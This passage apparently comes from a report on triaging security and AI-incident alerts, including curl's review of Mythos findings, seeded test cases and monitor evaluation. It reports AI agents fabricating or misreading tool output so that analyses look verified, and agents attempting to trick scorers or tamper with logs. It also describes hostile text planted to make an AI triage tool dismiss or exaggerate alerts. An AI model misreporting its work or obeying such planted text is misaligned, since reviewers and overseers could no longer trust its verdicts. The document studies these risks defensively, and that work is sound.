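In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) survey research on AI-written security reports and conclude that good writing is no longer a sign of careful work. They cite a study in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity even when the explanations were incorrect. They recommend testing each report as a hypothesis instead of trying to detect whether AI wrote it, since who wrote a report does not determine whether it is right.

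Reviewers still need to check flaws that an AI has reportedly confirmed. On May 6, 2026, a third party began scanning 178,000 lines of curl's code with Anthropic's Mythos model, and it later passed the results to the project. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. Curl's security team agreed with one, a low-severity flaw, and judged three others to be false positives.

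Five findings are too few to estimate how often Mythos is wrong, since one correct finding in five is consistent with a true precision of anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Curl was also a difficult test, because it is one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence, according to the scan's log, which Stenberg posted as *curl security review log* (2026). When few flaws remain, even a good detector's findings will include a larger share of false ones. Machine Herald also reports that Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 vulnerabilities that it patched in Firefox 150, so the model could evidently be very productive elsewhere.

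In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that countless people then repeated the claim that curl is among the most scrutinised code there is. They took a tool's failure to find much as evidence of curl's quality. For triage, the practical lesson is that "confirmed" was the scan's own label for the five flaws, and curl's team still had to work through all of them, as it did with the later batch of 45 that Stenberg described.

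AI agents can also misreport their own tests. Ding and colleagues describe agents that used other programs to analyse code, then misread or made up the output, so their analyses looked verified when they were not. A triage agent should therefore not be the only source for the results of its own tests. If separate software runs the reproducer and saves the output, a person can quickly compare it with the agent's verdict.

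#### Cost and hostile text

Using AI for this work can be expensive when the records are long. METR's investigators estimated that they spent about $400,000 on AI model credits in the Hugging Face case, where they had some 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is at most about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing all 5,009 alerts in the example would cost about $1.5 million a day. Ordinary triage should cost far less because most alerts concern much shorter records and need a simpler answer, but an attacker could raise the cost by making the fabricated sessions long.

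The results were not fully reliable either. METR called the AI agents that did most of its analysis "often-unreliable". Its classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators combined the two categories.

An attacker can also write text meant to influence the AI triage tool rather than a human reader. The reports and transcripts the tool reads include text from people it should not trust, and that text may contain instructions to dismiss or exaggerate an alert. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have documented that hostile wording can override a user's intent when models write code, but have not studied this systematically in security work. As a result, nobody can give a reliable failure rate.

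If the tool can only sort alerts and suggest reasons, an attacker who tricks it delays an alert, and a random check may still find it. The same trick is much more serious when the tool can close alerts for good or shut down systems. SANS lists a May 2026 paper by Marcio Enriquez on how attackers could manipulate AI-driven automatic responses into disrupting a business, which calls for limits on what such systems can do alone. Keeping untrusted text separate from the tool's own instructions is also sensible, though models sometimes follow instructions in the untrusted text anyway.

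### Measuring detection with seeded test cases

A team can't count the genuine alerts it missed, so a manager can place known cases, called seeded test cases, among the real alerts and measure how many of these known cases the reviewers catch. In the hospital example, a manager could prepare a transcript in which an agent copies a password file, give it an ordinary-looking customer name and add it to the queue.

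Airports do something similar with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, then tells the screener it was a test. The earlier study that slipped known cancers into a hospital's normal screening work was in effect also a seeded test, and it revealed misses that the hospital could not have discovered from its daily results.

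Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded cases. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the team opened an average of 4.1 genuine alerts during the flood, it would recognise about 2.5 of them, or between 1.5 and 3.3 across the confidence interval. Catching 60 of 100 seeded cases would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%. However, a team that can review only 500 alerts a day would have to spread 100 seeded cases over several weeks, and its performance might change during that time.

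Where the manager places the cases also affects what the score means. If 20 cases went into the flooded queue and the team picked alerts at random, reviewers would open only about two of them, and a low score would mostly reflect the team's limited capacity. If the manager gave the cases directly to reviewers, the score would reflect how well they recognise a genuine alert once they open it. A team needs both scores, because more staff would increase capacity but might not improve recognition.

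Seeded cases may also improve reviewers' performance, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Twenty seeded cases among 500 reviewed alerts would raise the share of apparently genuine cases from about 1% to about 5%. But the reviewers' score would then overstate how well they would do without the seeded cases. The score would also be too high if the seeded cases were easy to recognise, for example because they all used invented customers with no history. And a manager can only seed kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

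In AI monitoring, the closest proposal is *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test claims about the monitors there, such as that the monitors cover every internal use of AI and would detect an agent running without permission. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so an outside test helps check whether a monitor deserves trust. Their post sets out what evaluators should test but does not report detection rates. Evaluators could also seed cases for the human reviewers, so that the test covers every step from the agent's action to the reviewer's decision.

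### Operating during a flood

A team should agree on its rules before a flood starts, because it will have little time to debate them during one. One useful rule is to reserve part of the team's review capacity for severe claims. If 200 of the day's alerts claimed severe, ongoing harm and the team reserved 100 reviews for them, each would have a 50% chance of review instead of 10%.

A reserved queue works badly if a claim of severe harm is enough to qualify. If all 4,000 fabricated alerts went into it, each genuine alert there would have only about a 2.5% chance of review, worse than in a single queue. Alerts therefore need a quick check before they enter it, such as looking for a matching network record or calling the affected organisation. Curl's experience suggests that such a check can be fast. According to Stenberg, its team could quickly tell that most submissions were not serious enough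 for its private route. Researchers who are unsure can still use that route and let the team decide.

A second reporting route helps if the main one fails. It should have its own reviewers and separate software, or a flood could block both routes. Developers could give hospitals, power companies and other AI firms a telephone number and confirm their identities in advance. These organisations may notice a problem before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. The team should occasionally send a test warning by this route, since a failure might otherwise go unnoticed.

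Reviewers should not automatically dismiss reports based on who sent them. Someone could send junk in another person's name to get that person blocked, and a sender with a bad record may still notice a real problem. The team can group a prolific sender's reports and check a few at random, which takes little time and leaves the sender a way to report real problems.

Reviewers may favour well-known senders even when no rule tells them to. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts. The sender with the higher reputation score got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs, and the sender with the lower score did in 25%. The rest had equal scores. These figures may exaggerate the bias, because an accepted report itself raises its sender's score, and experienced researchers may supply better evidence in attachments that the comparison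 left out. To guard against such bias, reviewers could judge the evidence before they look at the sender's name.

Finally, a channel should publish its precision and its backlog. Outsiders could then tell whether a quiet month meant little had happened or nobody had read the reports. AI companies have begun to release similar information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

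Useful figures for an incident channel would include the number of reports, the number of different senders, the share of reports that reviewers have checked, the share of those that proved genuine, and the age of the oldest severe claim still waiting. Readers would also need the definition of "genuine", since curl's figures depended heavily on whether ordinary bugs counted. Publishing the backlog as it changes could help an attacker choose when to send a flood or find out whether one was working. A monthly figure would reveal much less, but someone with the power to add staff would still need to see the daily one.
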